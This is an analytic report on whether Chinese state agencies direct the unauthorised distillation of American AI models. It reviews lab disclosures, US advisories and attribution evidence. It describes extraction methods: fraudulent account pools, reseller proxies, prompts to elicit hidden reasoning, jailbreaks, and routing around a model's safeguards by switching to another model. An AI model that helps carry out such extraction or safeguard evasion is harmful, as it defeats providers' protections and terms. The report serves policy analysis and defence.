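# Do Chinese State Agencies Direct the Copying of American AI Models? The Evidence For and Against

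## What the claim says and what would prove it

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a large scale, in violation of their terms of use. In September three US agencies made the same accusation against six Chinese companies by name.

Public discussion often confuses the claim that Chinese companies copy American models with the claim that Chinese state agencies direct them to do so. Companies could be copying the models without any official having asked them to, since competition and a shortage of chips give them their own reasons.

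The accusations describe the Chinese government's role in different ways. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* refers to labs "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", which describes the Party's power over the labs but not whether it used that power here. A congressional committee's report, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed" without identifying, in that sentence, who directed it.

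Definitions can also obscure the difference between copying by a Chinese company and copying directed by the state. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines its subject as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or for entities under its "jurisdiction or direction". A private company in Shanghai meets that test because it is under Chinese jurisdiction, so a finding of adversarial distillation in this sense doesn't show whether anyone in government gave an instruction.

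The difference matters in practice because American prosecutors can charge someone with economic espionage only if a foreign government was involved, as Eichensehr (2020) points out in a study of how governments assign responsibility for cyberattacks.

### Weights, secrets and answers

People use "model theft" for three different acts. One is taking the model itself. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to smuggle out of a company's network. A thief who succeeded would have the model without hiring a research team, spending months on the work or paying for training.

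Another is taking trade secrets, such as chip designs, training recipes, datasets, or a research idea that fits in a sentence. The thief is typically an insider. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Toner cites an outside attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and extracted information about how the company develops its technology.

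The accusations of 2026 mostly concern unauthorised distillation, in which the copier opens accounts, pays for access, sends prompts and keeps the answers, without ever obtaining the model's weights. Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model this way; the copier can only speed up or skip parts of building its own. A theft of weights would immediately raise the question of state involvement, because breaking into a well-guarded network is the sort of work intelligence services do. Distillation points less clearly to a state, since anyone with an account and some money can buy answers.

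### How distillation works

Suppose a developer asks a strong model how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. The model replies that 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours and 16:40 to 17:05 is 25 minutes, so the journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. The developer stores the question and reply as a pair. In training, a weaker model receives the question and predicts the reply piece by piece, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the stored reply more probable. One pair has almost no effect, but millions of pairs chosen to cover a subject such as programming can improve the weaker model's skill in that subject and teach it to work in steps. Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

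CNAS describes three other ways developers use American models as teachers. They prompt the models to reveal their step-by-step reasoning, which providers often hide. They have the models filter errors out of training data. They also have the models grade the student model's attempts at hard problems, then use the grades as rewards in further training.

Most distillation is ordinary practice. Google makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and OpenAI sells customers distillation tools. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, another US policy institute, counts distillation as an attack when the intent is to extract capabilities in breach of the provider's terms. Those terms generally forbid using the outputs to build a competing model.

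How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is unsettled. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the companies' development strategy. Five months earlier, working from public information, Toner thought it unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. To measure the gain directly, analysts would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

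American providers close their services to users in China, so resellers known as transfer stations, or relay services, pass these users' requests on to the foreign models. According to CNAS, the resellers use two open-source Chinese programs to manage shared credentials, rent servers concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and sell through the shopping platforms Taobao and Xianyu, where the top seller of Claude access has passed 50,000 transactions. Their customers include ordinary programmers and researchers, so requests from a distillation campaign reach the American provider mixed in with everyday ones, such as requests for translations, which makes it harder to identify even the company behind the campaign. Some of this traffic crosses the networks of the state-owned companies China Telecom and China Unicom, but those networks carry a large part of all internet traffic in China.

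### Whether it is theft

No court had ruled on the matter by July, when *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* (Ruwitch, 2026), a report for American radio, reviewed the legal options. A copyright claim would be weak because US law has generally not treated AI-written answers as copyrightable. A breach of the terms of use would support a contract claim, but enforcing it against a company in China would be difficult. Toner thinks trade-secret law could apply where distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or illegal computer access, whatever the copier then does with the answers. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global, a Chinese business outlet, that American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to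 act on.

The US government also faces a charge of hypocrisy. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) notes that the US Department of Justice told a court on 1 September that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use, and that eight days later the security agencies published their advisory treating distillation as a malicious activity. China's Ministry of Commerce makes the same complaint. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. Some of those companies agree about the technique. Caixin Global reports that a July letter from Nvidia's chief executive, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft among others, urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate development with unauthorised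 data collection.

The double-standard argument is fair about training on other people's work, but it does not apply to the false accounts and evaded blocks, which US officials increasingly emphasise. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatening sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not. "Unauthorised distillation" is therefore a safer term than "theft". It also leaves the state's role open, since a government can order something lawful or ignore something unlawful.

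### The companies and the agencies

The six companies that the US agencies name are:

- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, whose R1 reasoning model made it famous in early 2025.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which develops the Qwen family.
- MiniMax, of Shanghai, maker of the M2 series.
- StepFun, also of Shanghai, maker of the Step models.
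- Z.ai, of Beijing, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

The Chinese state is less unified than such a list suggests. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and also does intelligence work. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and decides which AI services may open to the public, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and telecoms. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces, answers to the Communist Party. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher on Chinese cyber espionage, told Uren (2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*) that the provincial arms of the two security ministries often work "semi-independently". A provincial bureau could therefore commission work that no one in Beijing had approved, so anyone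 who claims state direction should name the body responsible.

### A ladder of state involvement

Analysts of cyberattacks faced this problem earlier. Healey (2011), in *The Spectrum of National Responsibility for Cyberattacks*, replaced the yes-or-no question of state involvement with a scale of ten categories. The scale runs from attacks that a government prohibits and helps stop, to attacks that its own forces carry out with outsiders. Healey (2012) explains the scale's purpose in *Beyond Attribution*. "Who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?", and tracing the attacking machines rarely answers either question.

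A shorter version with six rungs is enough for distillation. The examples are invented, and all concern the same imaginary AI company.

1. The state forbids it. The internet regulator bans training on outputs obtained through false accounts, and fines the company when it finds out.
2. The state does not know. Five engineers buy access from a transfer station and tell hardly anyone, inside the company or outside.
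3. The state knows and tolerates it. An MSS officer learns of the campaign from a contact at the company, writes a memo, and nobody acts on it.
4. The state encourages it. At a closed meeting an industry ministry official praises the company's method and urges other firms to learn from it.
5. The state directs it. A provincial security bureau hands the company a list of skills to extract from a named American model by the end of the quarter.
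6. The state does it. A PLA unit opens the accounts through a front company, collects the answers and trains its own model.

Common phrases cover several of these rungs. The European think tank interface, for example, applies Healey's scale and counts everything from encouragement upward as "state-backed", so the term covers both the official's praise and the bureau's list. Washington may reasonably hold Beijing responsible for copying that Beijing tolerates, but that would not be evidence that Beijing ordered it. International law has its own tests for when a company's act counts as an act of the state.

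### Telling one rung from the next

To show that officials tolerated the copying, and weren't simply unaware of it, one needs evidence that they knew, such as a briefing, an intercepted message or a report from inside the company. Uren recounts that the US government sent Beijing a formal protest in April 2026. After that, Chinese officials at least knew of the allegation, but the protest isn't evidence of what they knew in late 2024, when the campaigns were already under way according to US agencies.

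An agency tolerates copying if it knows about it and does nothing. To encourage copying, it has to act, for example by giving a company a payment or an award, and the act has to concern the copying itself. A grant for catching up with American models doesn't meet that standard if it doesn't specify a method, because the company decides how to catch up.

Showing that a state agency directed the copying takes still stronger evidence. An order would show it, and so would a tasking list dated before the collection began. A handover of data to a security agency is weaker evidence than it looks, because agencies can ask for, buy or download what a company made for its own reasons. It counts for much more if the company and the agency arranged it beforehand. Whether an agency directed the copying or did it itself depends on whose staff ran the accounts and who controlled them.

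If Beijing punished a company for refusing to distil rival models, that would be strong evidence of an order. Refusal without punishment is some evidence against a general order, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be an example. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. If the ban held and no penalty followed, Beijing was probably not requiring every large developer to distil, though it could still have asked a particular one.

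Similarity between campaigns is weak evidence that the state directed them. CNAS observes that three companies used similar methods against Anthropic and suggests the efforts were "possibly coordinated." But companies that buy from the same transfer stations would run similar campaigns even if no one coordinated them. Chinese hacking groups similarly moved together to hiding behind networks of hijacked home routers, and Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, told Uren that market forces probably led the change, with no mandate from the ministries. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) concludes more generally that the conditions under which a state is likely to have backed an attack are much narrower than people usually assume.

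Even a company's own management may not know about the copying. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the DeepSeek activity Anthropic reported was very likely the work of a small team, unknown to much of the company's training organisation. The US agencies instead describe an organised DeepSeek campaign across several providers. If the small-team account is right for some of the activity, evidence is needed to link the engineers' work to the company, and then to link the company to a ministry.

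| Kind of evidence | Highest rung it could establish |
| --- | --- |
| American companies' server records | None, unless the accounts trace to a state body; then "does it" |
| Official US assessments | Any rung, if the agencies publish the underlying evidence |
| Court records and leaked files | "Directs" or "does it", through orders, contracts or tasking lists |
| Chinese laws requiring cooperation | None; they show a power to direct, not its use |
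| Ownership, Party cells and state money | "Encourages", if the money rewards copying; "directs", if a Party or state body's instruction surfaces |
| Military and police use of the models | None from use alone; "directs", if an earlier contract called for the copying |
| Chinese authorities' conduct towards access to American models | "Encourages", if officials promote the copying; otherwise "knows and tolerates" |
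| Commercial motive | None; it offers an explanation that needs no state |

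## What American labs saw on their own servers

A company that sells access to an AI model can record every prompt and reply, along with the time, the paying account and the network address that sent the request. Most of the public evidence that Chinese companies distil American models comes from records like these. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described theirs in disclosures between February and September 2026.

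### Three disclosures in February

On 12 February OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo about DeepSeek. It made the memo public the same day, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI described accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" that disguised the source of their requests to get round its restrictions, and said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. Reuters quoted these passages in a report carried by The News, a Pakistani newspaper. Neither statement mentions a government official. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

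Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini, Google's model, write out its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested to Google that the copier wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. Google did not say which company or country was responsible.

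Eleven days later, in a post of 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a prompt and its reply. MiniMax produced over 13 million of them, aimed at programming and at Claude's ability to use other software. Anthropic noticed that campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot produced over 3.4 million exchanges and later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers.

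DeepSeek's total was much smaller, at over 150,000. It had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. It also asked for politically safe replies to sensitive questions, which at first looks more like a government's concern than a company's. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the post.

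### Alibaba in June, Kimi K3 in July

Anthropic next accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) dates the letter to 10 June, and Reuters reported its contents two weeks later. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June and called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (eWeek, 2026) puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000.

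The letter blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the Global Times. It also warned that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, a Claude model that Anthropic has not released to the general public. China could benefit in this way even if its government never asked for the copying.

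Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and described the accusation as an attempt to curb China's progress. Neither remark addresses whether Alibaba's staff ran the accounts.

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) describes as the most advanced widely available model at the time. Within a week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of targeting Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast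 US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers said there was no evidence for the accusation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation in a statement translated by CSET (2026, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenges the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. The ranking is some evidence that Moonshot did more than copy, but it doesn't show that Moonshot used no Claude outputs, because a developer can distil a model and then improve the result by other means.

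The dates are also inconclusive. eWeek reports that Fable 5 was restricted on 12 June, so the model existed by then, nearly five weeks before K3 came out. That might be long enough to collect Fable 5's answers for a late stage of K3's training, but it leaves little time to build a model of K3's size around them.

Anthropic's September account gives little support to the White House's version. Its figures for Moonshot run from May to July, which covers K3's release. In the one episode it describes in detail, the vast majority of Moonshot's requests went to Opus, a class of Claude model below Fable. The only attempt on Fable it reports came from a different company, Zhipu. Moonshot may still have bought Fable's answers from a reseller, in which case Anthropic would not have recognized the traffic as Moonshot's. US officials may also have evidence that Anthropic lacks or has not published.

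### Seven companies in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes distillation campaigns by seven labs based in China. Five of them are also on the US agencies' list, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. StepFun is on the agencies' list but not among Anthropic's seven.

| When Anthropic disclosed it | Company | Period of the count | Exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
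| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
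| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| September 2026 | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then used the transcripts to help train three successive versions of Qwen. Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal software for developing models. Alibaba again did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

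Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed its answers back, so people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek were reading Claude's output. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek selectively forwarded requests from customers who were using certain programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to gather more conversations.

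The remaining three companies used other methods. Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up reasoning it had already captured and to score other models' answers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect users' conversations.

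### From an account to a company

A distillation campaign against Anthropic uses thousands of accounts under false names, so the company's investigators first have to work out which accounts belong together. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and were active at coordinated times, which suggested that a single operator was spreading its requests across them. Investigators can also look at the prompts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts look like an effort to produce training data.

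The investigators then have to connect the group to a company. They can do this with request metadata, the technical information sent with a prompt. A programming tool might send a folder name that includes an engineer's username, which might also appear on the engineer's public profile. Anthropic has not published the metadata it relied on, but it says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing of the campaign against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other American companies had seen the same actors on their own systems.

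A match with several named employees is hard to dismiss. Timing alone is much weaker evidence, because Chinese developers release models every few weeks and almost any burst of traffic will come shortly before a launch.

Investigators can misattribute requests when companies share infrastructure. In February, Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once for both distillers and unrelated customers. In September, it reported that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all the requests from a shared pool of accounts to its largest user would overstate that company's total and miss the other users.

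The content of a prompt can also mislead, which matters especially for claims about the state. Among the requests that Moonshot relayed, Anthropic found some from a user, probably affiliated with the PLA, who was analysing surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. The requests that DeepSeek relayed included work for a Chinese police bureau and live credentials for a database of a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry. According to Anthropic, these users were customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek and did not know that Claude was answering. An analyst who saw only their prompts might wrongly conclude that the PLA or the Russian military held accounts with Anthropic.

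When SenseTime buys a stored conversation from a vendor, Anthropic's logs record only the original user and perhaps the reseller, so Anthropic can't use them to trace the conversation to SenseTime.

Interconnects' explanation that a small team was behind DeepSeek's earlier requests fits the summer's activity less well. To answer live customers with someone else's model, engineers have to change their company's public service and keep paying for the traffic. They probably couldn't do that for long without managers noticing. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the July activity links the accounts to Moonshot and DeepSeek as companies more strongly than the February evidence did.

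### What the counts measure

Outsiders cannot check any of these numbers because the logs belong to the companies making the accusations. Those companies have a good reason not to publish the logs whole, since they also contain other customers' data. But Anthropic could have released more than it did. For the network of fake dating apps in the same September report, it lists web domains and a server address that other investigators can look up. It provides no such list in the distillation section and does not name MiniMax's shell company.

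The two Alibaba figures show how much a count can depend on when the lab makes it. They cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May or later, they leave about 122 million of the September total unaccounted for. If all of those came after 5 June, they averaged more than two million a day. Alibaba may have sped up sharply after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic may have later recognised traffic that it had failed to connect with Alibaba in June. In the second case, the June figure included only what Anthropic could attribute by then, and the true total was higher.

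The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what the copier gained. Zhipu sent more than 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period, but most were to clean up reasoning it had already collected, so the total is a poor guide to how many new examples it obtained. Moonshot's total includes answers that it passed on to paying customers and may never have used for training. The figures also cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the figures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole relies on distillation.

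Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. This makes it plausible that the campaigns brought a substantial benefit, but it doesn't measure that benefit, which depends on which exchanges a developer keeps and how good its model already was.

Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported restricting chip exports to China. In a February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, discusses the June letter alongside the company's planned share listing, for which investors want to know how well it can defend its lead. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, objects to the term "distillation attacks." According to bayesiansapien's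 *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a summary of his May essay, he argues that the term conflates a standard training method with fraud, and that this confusion now drives bills in Congress.

These interests are a reason to treat claims about the size and importance of the campaigns with some caution, but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaigns happened. OpenAI accused DeepSeek independently, and a company that invented charges against named rivals would take a serious legal and commercial risk.

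### What the labs said about the state

Neither Google nor Anthropic said that a Chinese agency ordered the copying, and the passages of OpenAI's memo that reporters quoted don't say so either. Google Threat Intelligence Group came closest to saying the opposite, attributing the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world. It also wrote that in 2025 it observed no direct attacks on frontier models from the government-linked hacking groups it tracks. It was looking for such groups, and its report describes several based in China, including APT31, which used Gemini to plan intrusions against American targets. But a private company distilling Gemini at an official's request would have looked the same to Google as one acting on its own.

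Some summaries misstate whom the American labs blamed. *Hackers flooding Gemini AI with prompts to copy model capabilities* (ARY News, 2026) says Google blamed the distillation on adversaries in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea. Mahmood (2026), in written testimony to the House Select Committee, lists Google among the American companies that have accused Chinese companies, but the Google report he cites names no Chinese company. Summaries can also err in Beijing's favor. Particle News, a summary site, describes Anthropic as "noting no evidence of direct Chinese government coordination" in February. Anthropic's post does not say this, and the omission does not mean the company found that Beijing was uninvolved.

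Anthropic's silence about state direction is some evidence against it, for two reasons. Anthropic wants Washington's help against Chinese rivals and would gain a great deal from showing that Beijing directed them, so it would probably have disclosed any good evidence it had, unless US officials had asked it to keep quiet. Also, elsewhere in its September report, Anthropic describes people as state propagandists, suspected state-sponsored hackers or likely PLA affiliates, but it uses no such label for the seven labs.

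The relaying of customers' requests is also hard to reconcile with close supervision by China's security services. It sent police work, footage from cameras outside PLA facilities and live passwords from major Chinese companies to an American company's servers, and the American company read this material and wrote about it. An agency that controlled these operations would presumably have stopped the relaying. But an agency could still have asked for better models and left the method to the Chinese company, without knowing what the engineers would do.

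The records are more useful for judging whether the Chinese government tolerates the copying than whether it directs it. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek in February and the US government formally protested in April, yet in July DeepSeek was still running more than 860,000 exchanges a day. If the Chinese government had banned the practice by then, the ban was not working.

#### DeepSeek's politically safe answers

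The February post reports that DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for alternative answers, acceptable to a Chinese censor, to questions about dissidents, Party leaders and authoritarianism. This detail seems to point directly to the state, since a propaganda or security agency might well commission such a collection.

But DeepSeek would need the same answers even if no agency had ever contacted it. A chatbot offered to the Chinese public has to follow censorship rules, and one way to achieve this is to train it on thousands of examples of a model steering away from forbidden subjects. Anthropic itself thought this was the likely purpose of the requests. The requests show that Chinese rules shaped what DeepSeek wanted from Claude, but DeepSeek would have reason to send them with or without state direction, so they don't help establish whether anyone told it to use Claude. Questions that matched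 an agency's internal document would be better evidence of state direction, as would requests with no use in DeepSeek's own products.

Zhipu's interest in hacking skills also doesn't establish whether the state was involved. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu built practice challenges from public data on software flaws. It tried Fable on them first, gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way, and collected solutions from another American model instead. Intelligence services want models that can find flaws in software, but so do security companies and ordinary programmers, and the timing fits a product launch.

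#### When Anthropic did name a state

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes a hacking operation to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", which it labels GTG-1002. Anthropic's distillation reports make no such claim about the copying of its models. The operation, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, used Claude to break into other organisations' systems. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described the same campaign more cautiously, as "suspected state-sponsored". It also warned that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. If the attribution of GTG-1002 rested partly on the skill of the operation, that part of the case is now weaker.

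Anthropic explains its reasoning more fully for a Russian case in the 2026 report. One operator spoke Russian. The targets included Ukrainian officials, military intelligence and makers of drone components, and the activity was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an established hacking group. Much of the inference of state involvement rests on the choice of victims, since few people outside a government would want Ukrainian diplomats' emails. Investigators of distillation can't draw the same inference from what was taken, because the campaigns collected programming solutions and worked reasoning, which are most obviously useful to a company that trains AI models.

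## What US agencies assert and how Beijing answers

US intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, so they could find evidence that never reaches an AI company's servers, such as a ministry's instruction to DeepSeek. Since April 2025, American officials and members of Congress have made strong claims about what Chinese AI companies do for their government, but much weaker claims about the government's part in copying American models.

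### DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025

The House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. The report's subtitle calls DeepSeek the Chinese Communist Party's "latest tool for spying, stealing, and subverting" American export controls. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. The subtitle implies that the Party was using DeepSeek, but the finding on distillation does not cover whether the Party asked for it.

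In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said the support went beyond the military's use of models that anyone can download, and that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the procurement data. Even if the official was right, a company can sell to the armed forces without taking their orders on how to train its models, and the word "willingly" describes a supplier at least as well as a company under state direction.

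In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that, drawing on declassified intelligence, accused Alibaba of giving the PLA access to customers' data and telling it about unpatched software flaws. The newspaper could not verify these claims, and Alibaba called them false. If they are true, Alibaba and the PLA had a working relationship through which an officer could also have asked for a copy of Claude's abilities. But the reported allegations concern data and hacking, so showing that an officer made such a request would require further evidence.

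### April 2026

The House Select Committee on the CCP published a report in April 2026 on how China obtains American AI technology. One of its findings is that "China extracts frontier capabilities from American AI developers through industrial-scale fraud". The committee also asks Congress for penalties that would deter "Beijing's theft of American innovation". "China" can mean the government, the country's companies or both, so readers could take the finding as an accusation against the government. The committee is more careful about "steal", explaining that it uses the word in a "broader strategic sense" that includes conduct existing law does not clearly cover.

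Some of the report's evidence concerns the Chinese leadership. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should master core AI technologies and build hardware and software that it completely controls. Beijing also approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Xi's speech set a goal without specifying a method, but the chip approvals show that officials sometimes decide which companies may buy which American products. A similar approval for buying Claude's answers in bulk would be strong evidence of state involvement.

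On 23 April Michael Kratsios of the White House sent federal agencies NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. Its central accusation, quoted by Lawfare, is against "foreign entities, principally based in China". Kratsios called the campaigns "coordinated" and said they used jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. A company can coordinate thousands of accounts by itself, so "coordinated" doesn't imply that a government directed the campaigns.

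Journalists made the accusation stronger. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes the accused as "China-backed actors", and ASIS International wrote in its headline that China itself was engaged in the campaign. "Backed" would place the state at encouragement or higher on the ladder, while "based in" only refers to the companies' location.

Kratsios also promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios. The government therefore probably had some information the companies lacked, but he did not say whether any of it concerned Chinese officials.

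The State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise "adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February, as Collins reports in *'Extraction and distillation'*. Officials usually use "adversaries" for hostile states, but the examples here were private companies. The department wanted to warn other countries about using the distilled models, which did not require establishing who had ordered the copying.

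### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The advisory of 8 September is the most detailed official account of the copying. In it, the FBI, the NSA (which intercepts foreign communications) and CISA (the civilian agency for cyber defence) accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The NSA, CISA and FBI refer to the Chinese government's knowledge in two places. In the executive summary, they write that the six named companies extracted the tokens "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution, they write that the Chinese AI sector turned to a strategy of distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". An official could learn about the sector's general strategy from newspapers or a conversation with an engineer, but would need a report from inside StepFun or from someone watching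 its traffic to know that the company was running a particular pool of accounts. The agencies don't specify which kind of knowledge they mean.

The agencies also don't specify which officials knew, or when. Their wording would cover either an official at a security ministry's provincial bureau or a member of the Politburo. Washington formally protested in April 2026, and after that "likely" would be an oddly cautious word for officials' knowledge of the allegations. The agencies may mean that officials knew earlier, or that they knew the allegations were true.

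#### How likely is "likely"?

American intelligence analysts have a standard vocabulary for probability. The Director of National Intelligence set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which gives these ranges:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
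| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the agencies' assessment would leave a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the Chinese government did not know. A government body can't direct a campaign it doesn't know about, so direction can't be more probable than awareness. If the probability of awareness is 70 per cent, the probability of direction is at most 70 per cent, and it should be much lower because governments know about many things they never ordered.

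The agencies do not define "likely" or cite the directive alongside either statement. The directive covers analysis by the intelligence community, which includes the NSA and the FBI's intelligence staff but not CISA, whereas this advisory gives companies practical advice. The range of 55 to 80 per cent is therefore only a reasonable guess at what the agencies meant.

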